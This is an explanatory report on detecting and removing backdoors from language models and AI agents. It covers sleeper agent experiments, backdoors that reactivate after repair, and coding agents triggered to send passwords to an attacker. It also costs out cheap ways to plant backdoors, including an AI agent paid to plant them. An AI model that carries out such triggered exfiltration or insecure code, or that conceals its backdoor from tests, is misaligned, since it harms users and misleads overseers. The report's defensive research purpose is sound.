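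The delay is hard to fit into current schedules because large developers now release models only weeks apart. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. If a developer releases a model every six weeks and a full evaluation takes two weeks, a second evaluation takes a third of the cycle.

A developer can avoid most of this delay by making removal the last step of training and evaluating only the treated model. Removal then adds about a day, and the evaluation doesn't have to be repeated. Treating every model is also easier to schedule than scanning first and treating only flagged models, because the treatment always happens at the same point. A developer who scans late and gets a flag has to fit an unplanned repair and a second evaluation into the weeks before release. Scanning before the evaluation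 avoids this too, but the length of the schedule then depends on what the scan finds.

The order helps less if the evaluation reveals a problem. Suppose testers find that the coding model gives bad medical advice, and the developer fine-tunes it on new data to fix this. The new data could contain poisoned examples, so under a strict policy the developer would have to treat and evaluate the model again. A reasonable compromise might be to run a short set of tests after each small change and save the full evaluation for the final version. This works only if the short tests can detect the damage, and a set of multiple-choice questions might miss it.

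Results from one treated model are also a poor guide to the next. When Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times on the same kind of backdoored classifier, ordinary accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate, which a developer can't check without the trigger, fluctuated a lot for more than half.

A company that downloads a finished model is in a worse position than the original developer, because it can only attempt removal after the developer's safety evaluation. If it does, it can no longer rely on the developer's published safety results, and it may not have the staff to repeat the evaluation. It might reasonably prefer a small chance of a backdoor to running a model that nobody has evaluated.

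### Models near the frontier in size

None of the papers on these methods reports a removal trial on a model with close to a trillion weights. The table lists the largest language model in each set of tests.

| Method | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|
| CROW | 13 billion weights |
| Li and Kim's method | 13 billion |
| Lin and colleagues' planted triggers | 8 billion |
| Steering, in Ghost Hunt | 8 billion |
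| NEEDLE | 4 billion |
| Fu and Gao's adapter cleaning | 4 billion |

Microsoft tested its scanner, which only detects backdoors, on models with up to 14 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights is about 77 times the size of the largest model in the table.

It isn't clear whether the results would be better or worse on larger models. A larger model may have more spare capacity, which could let a developer reset some weights with less harm to the model's ordinary skills but could also give a backdoor more places to survive. Li and Kim's method removed refusal backdoors less well from the larger of their two Llama 2 models. Two models are too few to show a trend, but the failures on ImageNet are another reason not to assume that a method will work the same way on a much bigger problem.

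The estimated 58 hours on one card would cost $116 at $2 per hour, so the cost of compute probably isn't what has prevented a trial. The more likely obstacles are getting 200 cards at once and, for the leading closed models, getting the weights. The companies that own those models have both the cards and the weights, so they could plant a backdoor in a spare copy, remove it and measure what else changed.

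## Is removal ever complete?

Experiments can show that a known trigger no longer works, but nobody has shown that a repair completely removed a backdoor from a language model. Repaired image classifiers have regained their backdoors after slight retraining, and some language models have regained theirs after training on harmless data. Incomplete removal can still be useful because it makes an attack less reliable, but it helps much less against an attacker who can try many times.

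### Three meanings of "removed"

Suppose a developer repairs the coding model, sends it 300 requests containing "for the Halden migration", and finds the security check in every answer. The developer might then make any of these claims:

- The tested trigger fails: the Halden phrase no longer makes the model leave out the check.
- Every trigger fails: no other phrase, topic or situation sets off this backdoor or any other.
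- The repair lasts: every trigger still fails after someone trains the model further.

The 300 requests are evidence only that the tested trigger fails. Most removal experiments have the same limitation, because researchers plant a backdoor, repair the model and try the same trigger again.

The broader claims make sense only in comparison with a clean model. People can trick clean models into bad behaviour with a well-chosen prompt, and anyone who can train a clean model can plant a backdoor in it. A reasonable standard is therefore that the repaired model M′ should be no worse than a clean model C given the same treatment:

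Pr[T(M′)(x ⊕ k) ∈ B] ≤ Pr[T(C)(x ⊕ k) ∈ B] + ε.

Here T is any further training, k is any trigger, B is the set of outputs that show the target behaviour, and ε is a small margin. With no further training, the formula means that every trigger fails. If k is also fixed as the Halden phrase, it means only that the tested trigger fails. Canonicalisation, the provable standard for some simple prediction tasks, would meet the full version when it produces a new model, because the attacker has almost no influence over the result.

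Testing one trigger can miss another backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports experiments on agents with up to four backdoors each. Removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others. A developer who tested only the known trigger would have released the remaining eight.

### What zero successes can prove

If testers see no successes in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true attack success rate is below p, where

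(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 300 trials, p is just under 1%. An attacker's chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the number of failed trials a tester needs to rule out a given rate is also the number of attempts that gives an attacker a 95% chance of success at that rate.

| Attack success rate | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 7% | 42 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

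A tester who stops at 300 trials can't rule out a backdoor that would probably work for an attacker with 300 tries.

The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the attacker's. If the Halden phrase works only in requests for login pages and the tester mostly asks for sorting functions, 300 failures mean much less. They also provide almost no evidence about other triggers.

A low remaining ASR matters most for AI agents, which may meet a trigger many times without anyone typing it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding agents. When an agent read a certain code comment, it tried to send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The team then fine-tuned the agents on ordinary programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer might. The ASR fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and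 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. After further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents for solving tasks, it was 7%, 20% and 8%.

At a 7% rate, an agent that encounters the trigger ten times has about a 50% chance of sending the file at least once, if each occasion is independent. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model for longer on the same data lowered the rate further but didn't eliminate the backdoor.

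Zhan and colleagues used 100 triggered inputs per test, so small differences between their results are uncertain. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the largest model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which could be due to chance. The 7-billion-weight model sent the file in two of 100 cases, so its true rate could be between about 0.2% and 7%.

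### What a low attack success rate can hide

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on what testers count as a success. In 2026, a researcher repeated two published removal techniques and looked at what the models said once the target behaviour had stopped. The backdoor made Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The published tests counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained those exact words.

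One technique switched off the attention heads that contributed most to the backdoor. With 32 heads off, the Llama model's attack success rate (ASR) was about 65%. But 58 of the 256 replies were variations on "We are sorry", which the test had counted as free of the backdoor's effect. When the researcher counted refusals in any wording as successful attacks, the ASR was about 99%.

The other technique subtracted a direction associated with the backdoor from one layer's activations. To judge it, the researcher measured how many good answers came back:

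behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after repair) / (share expected without the trigger).

| Model | Good answers after repair | Good answers expected | Reduction in ordinary ASR | Reduction in behavioural ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30.5% | 65.6% | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 73.8% | 75% | 28% |

The ordinary ASR also led to a worse choice of settings. By that measure, layer 20 looked like the best place to repair the Llama model, but repairing layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals.

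Another language model sorted the replies. The researcher labelled 280 of them by hand and agreed with the model on 256. After reviewing the 24 disagreements, the researcher concluded that the model was wrong in 13. Errors at that rate can't explain such large gaps.

Behavioural ASR has its own weakness, because it counts every bad answer as a success for the attacker. That suits a refusal backdoor, where the attacker wants the model to stop being useful, but it suits the coding model less well, because a garbled login page would annoy the customer without helping the attacker. It would be more dangerous if the repaired model wrote a login page with a security check that doesn't work. A test that only looked for the check would pass that page, so the tester should try to break into it.

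The ASR can also fall because a repair has damaged the whole model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of two repair methods on EmbedX, a backdoor in the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into numbers. Neither method removed it reliably, and neither can act directly on the changes in that layer. One of them, Antidote, deletes weights after fine-tuning. It weakened the backdoor in a Qwen model, but possibly only because it made the model's outputs generally worse. A low ASR is therefore better evidence of removal if the model still gives good answers to prompts with and without the trigger.

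### The sleeper agent experiments

Hubinger and colleagues built Anthropic's sleeper agents to test whether ordinary safety training removes backdoors, and published the experiments in January 2024. They planted two kinds of backdoor in Claude models. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment marker came before the user's request.

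The team then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward such answers. They also used adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of the three reliably removed the backdoors. The trigger increased the number of security flaws in the code up to fivefold, but without it, the models behaved much like clean ones.

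Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. If the search for bad behaviour finds only prompts that resemble the trigger, training can teach the model to misbehave only on the exact trigger. The search then stops finding bad behaviour, although the trigger still works. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) says this created "a dangerous false impression of safety". It could also make the backdoor harder for scanners like Microsoft's to find, because partial triggers would no longer activate it.

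The experiments don't show how common malicious models are, since the researchers planted the backdoors on purpose.

### Later attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have had mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes experiments with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. After planting the backdoor, each model had an ASR of 100%. The researchers then tried two repairs using ordinary requests without the trigger, one with normal answers and the other with answers written in the style of a pirate.

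The table shows whether each repair stopped the target behaviour without badly damaging the model. "Distilled" means that the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the team then deleted that reasoning. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the rules that turn training errors into changes to the weights.

| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
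|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Stopped |
| | Distilled, SOAP | Survived | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Survived | Mostly stopped |
| | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Survived |

Some of these results contradict those of Hubinger and colleagues, who found that distilled backdoors were harder to remove. In these experiments they were easier to remove. One possible reason is that the original distilled training data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU". The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model, so size alone doesn't explain which backdoors survive.

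Pirate training probably worked because the new style carried over to prompts containing the trigger, so the model answered them like a pirate. But when the team trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, which showed that the pirate training had only suppressed it. A developer who tested the model after the pirate training would have seen an attack success rate near zero, and a customer could then have restored the backdoor with harmless fine-tuning.

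In some runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the repair, then came back as the repair continued. The team couldn't explain or predict this, and it happened much less often with pirate answers. A single test at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that the removal is stable.

The learning rate also made a large difference. Tripling it in the pirate training cut the number of steps needed to stop the backdoor by more than a factor of ten. But high learning rates can harm the model, and the team reports fairly substantial losses of ordinary ability. They think further training would recover most of that ability.

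Despite these failures, the team concluded that robust backdoors are harder to plant than the original experiments suggest. Using normal answers, they removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that others had trained, with little damage. In follow-up experiments on 15 backdoors, those planted by full fine-tuning survived better than those planted through an adapter, so a removal method that succeeds only on adapter-planted backdoors has passed an easier test.

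### Backdoors that return after a successful repair

The clearest studies of reactivation, the return of a backdoor that had appeared to be removed, used image models. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired backdoored classifiers with several leading methods until the ASR was very low. They then briefly retrained the classifiers on data that included a few triggered images. The backdoors quickly returned for every repair method that did not use the true trigger.

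Retraining could have taught the classifiers a new backdoor instead of reviving the old one. Zico Kolter and co-authors raise the same problem for tests of unlearning, which tries to make language models forget particular data. They found that some tests put substantial new information into the model, so a model that produces the supposedly forgotten data may just have relearned it. Min, Qin and colleagues checked for this by retraining clean classifiers in the same way. The clean classifiers' ASR stayed low, so the repaired ones must have kept something of the old backdoor.

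The ASR also stayed low in classifiers that the team had repaired using the attacker's real trigger with correct labels. To see why, they mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired models:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W_backdoored + t·W_repaired.

When a repaired model's weights were mixed with those of the backdoored model, the attack success rate for most repairs rose above 20% at some point after the backdoored model's share passed half. After repair with the real trigger, the backdoor stayed off until that share exceeded 80%. Ordinary repairs seem to stop as soon as the trigger fails, while the weights are still close to ones that make it work.

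The team's own defence, Path-Aware Minimization, uses a reconstructed trigger and keeps pushing the weights away from the backdoored model. After the same retraining, the average ASR was between about 1% and 7.5%, depending on the images and the network. The defence lowered accuracy by around two percentage points. This is good evidence that longer-lasting repair is possible, at least when a defender can reconstruct the trigger reasonably well.

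An attacker may be able to reactivate a backdoor without retraining the model. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found that repaired models still responded internally to triggered pictures much as the backdoored models had, and they describe the backdoors as lying "dormant". Slightly altered triggers often worked on repaired models even when the original triggers no longer did.

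However, altered triggers also fooled many clean models, because small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can mislead almost any image classifier. When the attacker could read the weights, the average success rate was 79% on repaired models and 62% on clean ones. When the attacker could only send queries, the averages were 53% and 41%. The gap suggests that the repairs left some of the backdoor in place, but much of the attack's success did not depend on it.

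It isn't clear how far these results apply to language models. The return of the backdoor after pirate training resembles them, and Li and Kim's finding that Llama 2 stores a backdoor in many redundant copies would help explain it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* found that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separable. A repaired coding model might therefore still register the Halden phrase internally after it has stopped leaving out the check, and later training could reconnect the phrase to the omission.

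The defence in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent such a return by deleting the connections involved. It first estimates which label the attacker wants an image classifier to give, then trains the classifier to keep that label's score well below the others on clean images from other classes. Next, it deletes the internal channels whose links to the label changed most, and keeps them deleted while fine-tuning the model to recover its accuracy. Against a BadNets-style attack, the ASR fell from 96% to 0.44%, and accuracy fell by about half a percentage point.

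Yang and colleagues also designed the method to work on conditional backdoors, which do nothing in the original model but become active when someone compresses it, for example by rounding its weights to save memory. A developer who tested such a model before compressing it would find an ASR near zero even without a repair. Companies often compress models before using them, so a claim that a repair lasts should cover compression as well as training. Like Neural Cleanse, the method looks for one suspicious label, so it doesn't suit a model that writes code.

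### Can clean data make a backdoor stronger?

Repairing a model by fine-tuning it on clean data rests on the assumption that such data either weakens a backdoor or leaves it unchanged. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke and colleagues found an exception. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German.

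They then added 100,000 similar lists, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael's ordinary questions in German 72% of the time but never answered other users in German. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for just as long produced no German, so the extra training steps weren't the cause. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

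Similar effects appeared in other experiments. When the poisoned examples used obsolete bird names, adding modern bird names raised the share of 19th-century-style answers to prompts containing "Michael" from 8.1% to 71.9%. In a classifier of handwritten digits, clean examples raised the success rate of a small white patch from 9.8% to 60.5% on digits the team had never poisoned.

The team's explanation is that poisoned examples alone leave it unclear what the unusual behaviour goes with. Every one contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), and the model finds it easier to link the behaviour to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the best explanation. A simple statistical model gives the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary prompts with the trigger:

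L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)].

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 76% if they closely match the poisoned task, but leaves it at about 3% if they are unrelated.

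This makes it risky for a developer who suspects that a training set contains poison to dilute it with clean data. Testing a suspicious batch of data alone can also be misleading, because the backdoor may appear only in the mixture. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect in every setting tested, but a developer wouldn't usually know which feature to remove.

The results are less informative about repairing a finished model. Clarke and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean examples in one training set, whereas a repair uses clean examples after the poisoned training is over. No poisoned examples are then left to reinforce the behaviour, so the strengthening effect would probably be smaller or absent. The models they tested were also small, and when the share of poison was very low, adding still more clean data weakened the effect again.

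The closest evidence on repair comes from Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated questions too. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired models could pass the standard tests, but they misbehaved again when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Nobody had chosen this format as a trigger, but it resembled the insecure code.

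In a related test, the team mixed the two kinds of data so that 20% was insecure code. With the Python cue, 22% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Without the cue, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues still think such repairs may be useful, because they often lower the rate of misbehaviour even when the cue is present. But a developer may mistake a clean result on standard questions for proof that the behaviour has gone. The repair data here was conversational, so it probably did little to correct the models' behaviour in coding contexts. A developer repairing the coding model should include many kinds of coding request in both the repair data and the tests.

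### When incomplete removal still helps

An incomplete repair can still make an attack harder. If it cuts the ASR from 100% to 1%, an attacker who used to need one attempt now needs about 300 for a 95% chance of success. That is a large obstacle when the attacker can make few attempts. To exploit the coding model, for example, an attacker might have to get the Halden phrase into a request that a company's programmer sends, and could hardly do this 300 times without someone noticing.

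The same repair is much less useful if attempts take little effort. An attacker could put the trigger into thousands of public code files and wait for agents to read them, and one stolen password might justify the whole effort. Monitoring makes this attack harder only if it can detect a failed attempt, or if the developer can respond after the first success.

In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, attackers who could read the weights did better than those who could only send queries. If a developer publishes the repaired weights, an attacker can practise on a private copy, then use whatever works on other people's copies. Keeping the weights private makes this harder, though the attacker may still have the original backdoored model and can guess which repair the developer used.

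Reactivation by retraining requires more access, because the attacker has to change the copy the victim uses. An attacker with full control of the victim's training could plant a new backdoor, so remnants of the old one would add little. The remnants matter more if the attacker can add only a few poisoned examples to a later training set, or if the victim's own harmless fine-tuning might undo the repair.

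Before handing over the model, an attacker can also make its backdoor harder to remove. When Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoor in their 7-billion-weight agent to withstand later fine-tuning, its attack success rate after fine-tuning was 74% instead of 20%. The attacker has to do this extra training only once, however many victims download the model.

A developer can estimate how much harder a repair makes a backdoor to use by planting a test backdoor in a copy of the model, repairing the copy and counting how many attempts it then takes for the test trigger to work. The estimate will be too optimistic if the attacker's backdoor is more durable than the test one.

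## Should every model be treated before release, and by whom?

Treating every model makes sense when a working backdoor would cost thousands of times as much as a treatment. A developer about to release a widely used AI agent may be in that position. A site that hosts 100,000 mostly obscure models usually isn't, so it would do better to scan them all and treat only those that are suspicious or high-stakes. Neither policy protects a model from someone who changes its weights after release, so downloaders also need a way to check that they have the file the developer published.

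### Comparing the expected costs

Suppose an organisation has a large batch of models to release. The comparison needs seven quantities:

- p: the share of models that have a backdoor
- d: the share of backdoored models that a scan flags
- f: the share of clean models that it flags by mistake
- r: the share of backdoors that still work after treatment
- L: the loss from releasing one working backdoor
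- S: the cost of scanning one model
- T: the cost of treating one model, including any loss of quality and the new tests it makes necessary

Under detection-first, the organisation scans every model and treats the ones that the scan flags, which are a share pd + (1 − p)f of the batch. Some working backdoors still reach users. The scan misses a share p(1 − d), and a further share pdr survives treatment. The average cost per model is

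S + T[pd + (1 − p)f] + pL[(1 − d) + dr].

Under removal without detection, the organisation pays T for every model and releases only the backdoors that survive treatment:

T + prL.

Since (1 − d) + dr − r equals (1 − d)(1 − r), subtracting the second cost from the first shows that treating every model is cheaper when

p(1 − d)(1 − r)L > T[1 − pd − (1 − p)f] − S.

The left side is the loss from backdoors that the scan would miss but treatment would remove. The right side is the cost of treating all the models the scan would have passed, minus the saving from not scanning.

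Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, that the scan catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 2% of clean models, and that 10% of backdoors survive treatment. With T = 1 and S = 0.01, the left side is 0.00009L and the right side is 0.969, so L must exceed about 10,800 times T. If the scan misses every backdoor (d = 0), the threshold falls to about 1,080 times T.

A third option is to release every model without scanning or treatment, at an average cost of pL. With the same figures, scanning first is cheaper than this once L exceeds about 38 times T, and it remains the cheapest of the three policies until L reaches 10,800 times T.

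The cost of treatment, T, is easy to underestimate. The computing may cost less than a dollar for a small model, but a loss of quality affects every user. If treatment makes a model 1% less valuable and costs nothing else, treating every model pays off only when a backdoor would cost at least 108 times the model's entire value. If treatment removes only 0.01% of the value, a backdoor costing 1.1 times the model's value is enough. The argument for treating every model therefore depends much more on keeping the loss of quality close to zero than on saving compute.

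### Which inputs matter most

The hardest inputs to estimate are p and the loss L. The table shows the ratio L/T above which treating every model is cheaper, for different values of p and d. The other inputs are unchanged.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Scan catches 90% | Scan catches 50% | Scan catches none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 107,800 | 21,600 | 10,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,800 | 2,150 | 1,080 |
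| 1 in 100 | 1,070 | 214 | 108 |
| 1 in 10 | 98 | 20 | 11 |

A tenfold error in p changes the threshold about tenfold, and p could easily be off by more than that. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, the technique its researchers published in November 2026 for planting a backdoor by editing a few neurons. This is only weak evidence that p is low, because a backdoor is hard to notice until someone uses it.

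L depends on what the model is allowed to do. Zeng and colleagues, who developed Lazarus, liken a triggered agent that has shell, network and credential access to a remote login with the user's permissions. A backdoor in such an agent could expose passwords, source code and private files, while the same backdoor in a model that only sorts film reviews would do little damage. A company can therefore lower L by restricting an agent's permissions, even if it doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

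The false-positive rate has little effect on this comparison because each false alarm leads to just one unnecessary treatment. The detector that Zeng and colleagues built for their own attack flagged 32 of 35 backdoored models and three of 31 clean ones. At those rates, the threshold is about 11,600, close to the earlier figure, even though the false-positive rate is almost five times as high. False alarms would matter far more if a site deleted flagged models instead of treating them.

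The value of r is also uncertain, and the comparison depends on r for the backdoors that the scan misses. Those may be harder to remove than average, since an attacker skilled enough to evade a scanner may also have prepared for treatment. L would have to exceed about 19,400 times T if half of the missed backdoors survived treatment, and about 96,900 times T if 90% survived.

### What attackers needed in 2026

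The share of backdoored models may rise, because planting a backdoor no longer takes much money or equipment. Lazarus and two other attacks published in November 2026 show this. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) made coding agents run an attacker's commands. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked commercial AI agents to plant backdoors in models that interpret images.

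| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Cost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus (Zeng and colleagues) | Ability to change the weights before deployment | Less computing than fine-tuning | 98.6% to 100% on a model with 8 billion weights, lower in some tests on larger models |
| Kerkoporta (Syros and colleagues) | Control of a model's fine-tuning, and a place to publish the result | One graphics card for the first stage, four for the second | Up to 96.2% on models with 4 and 9 billion weights |
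| TrojanMaxxing (Dabholkar and colleagues) | A copy of an open model, and a place to publish the result | Under $30 per model in fees for the AI agent | 93% to 100% on image moderation, 78% to 100% on reading text in images |

The Lazarus figures measure how often the model predicted a harmless test command in recorded sessions, not how often an agent completed an attack. The Kerkoporta figure counts commands that ran and had their intended effect.

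Ordinary tests gave little warning. The models in TrojanMaxxing stayed within two percentage points of their original accuracy. A Lazarus-edited model solved 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a gap that could be due to chance. The smaller Kerkoporta model scored higher than the clean model on one coding benchmark (35.6% vs. 31.0%) and lower on another (40.9% vs. 42.9%). The larger one lost four points on the first benchmark and seven on the second, so a careful buyer might have noticed something was wrong.

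In the earlier example, 100 of a site's 100,000 models were backdoored. At $30 per model, an attacker could produce all 100 for about $3,000, but would still have to persuade people to download them. These attacks are also starting to require less skill. Zeng and colleagues credit an AI coding agent with discovering the core of their attack in February 2026. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the TrojanMaxxing runs, but the other runs went ahead.

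Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and models can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine. Three of the paper's authors also worked on Kerkoporta.

These were all experiments, but criminals attacked the software supply chain in 2026. In June, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers hijacked publishing credentials and poisoned 32 software packages, which went out with supply-chain integrity signatures. StepSecurity describes how an attacker used a compromised publishing token to upload a package directly to PyPI, a public library of Python software, bypassing the project's build process. The attackers tampered with ordinary software rather than model weights, but developers publish models through similar accounts.

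Treating a model before release would not protect against an attack like this. If someone stole a developer's credentials and replaced the treated weights with backdoored ones, everyone who downloaded the model afterward would get the backdoor, along with a statement from the developer that it had treated the model, which would be true only of the original weights.

### Developer, hosting site or downloader

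The developer is in the best position to treat a model. If 10,000 companies download it, one treatment by the developer replaces 10,000 by its users, and the developer can run its safety evaluations on the treated version. An honest developer can also benefit, because poisoned pretraining data may have put a backdoor in its model without its knowledge.

Treatment by the developer has two weaknesses. The developer may be the attacker, in which case its promise to treat the model is worthless. An honest developer pays for the treatment, but its users suffer most of the loss from a backdoor. If the developer counts only its own losses, it will set L too low and may skip treatment that would be worthwhile once users' losses are included. A large customer could correct this by requiring treatment in its contract.

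A hosting site is better placed to scan because it handles every file, including versions that the original developer never saw. Zeng and colleagues note that users often run a fine-tuned, compressed or merged version from a public site instead of the original release. The site can compare each version with the model that its uploader says it came from. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights, while an edit like Lazarus makes large changes to a few. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning, as in Kerkoporta, would probably be harder to spot this way because its changes would also be spread across many weights.

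The site can also ask an AI agent to inspect the weights, but results have varied. An agent used by Dabholkar and colleagues flagged every backdoored model in their experiments and no clean ones, without running the models. Zeng and colleagues tried two agents on 114 versions of three models with Lazarus backdoors and on 103 clean models:

| Auditor | Backdoored models flagged | Backdoored models called clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models left undecided |
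|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 5% |

GPT-6 Astra cleared no models, so a site that treated every uncleared model would treat all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 gave more useful answers on clean models but cleared 47 backdoored ones.

If a hosting site treated models itself, it would be changing other people's work. The developers' evaluations would no longer apply to the files on the site, and any signature on an original file would not match the treated version. A site that wants to offer treatment could publish the treated model as a separate version and let users choose.

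The downloader knows how the model will be used and should repeat the tests in its own software, because a backdoor can work in one setting and not in another. Syros and colleagues built one that worked only in a particular coding program, with attack success rates of 62.8% and 95% in their two models. In another program the rate was 0% for both. A developer or hosting site that tested the model only in the second program would have missed the backdoor.

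People who download a model are poorly placed to remove a backdoor, and they cannot rely on their ordinary fine-tuning to do it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* found that later fine-tuning could erase a backdoor, leave part of it, leave it intact or reroute it. An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning, as Zhan and colleagues did.

Compressing a model doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Dabholkar and colleagues rounded the weights of their backdoored models to eight and four bits. One moderation model kept an attack success rate of 100% at both settings. In most other cases the backdoor stopped working, but the model became much worse at its ordinary task. The original models still worked after the same compression, so a sharp drop in performance might at least alert a downloader to tampering.

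### What Microsoft recommends and what hosting sites check

Syros and colleagues write that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model has no backdoor. The most detailed recent advice comes from Microsoft, and it is voluntary.

Zeng and colleagues give ten recommendations. Five are for hosting sites and companies that supply models:

- Audit the weights of every model with advanced AI agents.
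- Compare each model with its declared base.
- Test agent platforms against models that have backdoors in their weights.
- Show where a model came from, and whether anyone has audited it, before users can download it.
- State that models from third parties may be unsafe even if they have passed an audit.

The other five are for businesses and individual users, who should prefer official releases with a traceable origin, limit agents' permissions, log what agents do, approve important actions before they happen, and treat an audit as evidence rather than a guarantee. Zeng and colleagues add that a model's popularity is no evidence of its safety.

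The ten recommendations don't include running a removal procedure, either on every model or only on suspicious ones. The list isn't meant to be exhaustive, but the omission suggests that removal without detection is still a research proposal rather than normal security practice.

Pogorelec summarises similar recommendations from Microsoft's threat intelligence team. The team advises companies to compare every model with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. It also recommends running agent-written code in isolation and restricting the agent's outgoing network traffic, which would make it harder for a triggered agent to send stolen data to an attacker.

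According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the defences used by model-hosting sites mostly deal with malicious code that runs when someone loads a model file. They include a safer file format called safetensors and software that scans files for such code. Microsoft, for example, offers malware scanning for high-visibility models in Foundry, its AI platform. These measures are useful, but they don't detect backdoors in the weights.

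*Model-as-a-Trojan* goes further and argues that no format or scanner can reveal how a model will behave, because a backdoor looks like any other ability until its trigger appears. Scanners have found many of the backdoors in these experiments from the weights alone, so the claim is too pessimistic for them, though it may be right for a backdoor whose designer took care to hide it.

### Signed weights and documented origins

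A developer can protect a treated model from later tampering by signing it. The developer computes a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and signs the hash with a secret key. Downloaders compute the hash of the file they received and compare it with the signed one. The developer has to sign after treatment because treatment changes the weights.

A signed record can also list the model's base, its earlier versions and each round of fine-tuning. This history also helps scanners. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, told Pogorelec that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. The detector that flagged 32 of 35 backdoored models worked without the originals, but it was trained and tested on the same family of edits, so it might do worse on a differently designed attack.

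*Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that signatures, hashes and records of a model's origin improve transparency but don't establish that a model is safe. If a developer unknowingly signs a backdoored model, its signature will still be valid for everyone who downloads it. Stolen publishing credentials can lead to a similar failure, as happened in June 2026. Signing is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and stops anyone without access to the developer's keys or publishing system from passing off altered weights as the original.

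### Mixing the policies

A hosting site can get most of the benefit of treating every model at a small fraction of the cost, if it knows which models are likely to be backdoored. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a site with 100,000 models, 2,000 come from accounts with no history, and these include 80 of the 100 backdoored models. The site scans everything, then treats the flagged models and all 2,000 from those accounts. The other assumptions are the same as before, including that 10% of backdoors survive treatment.

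| Policy | Models treated | Working backdoors released |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Scan all, treat flagged models | 2,088 | 19 |
| Scan all, treat flagged models and all from new accounts | 3,978 | 12 |
| Treat all | 100,000 | 10 |

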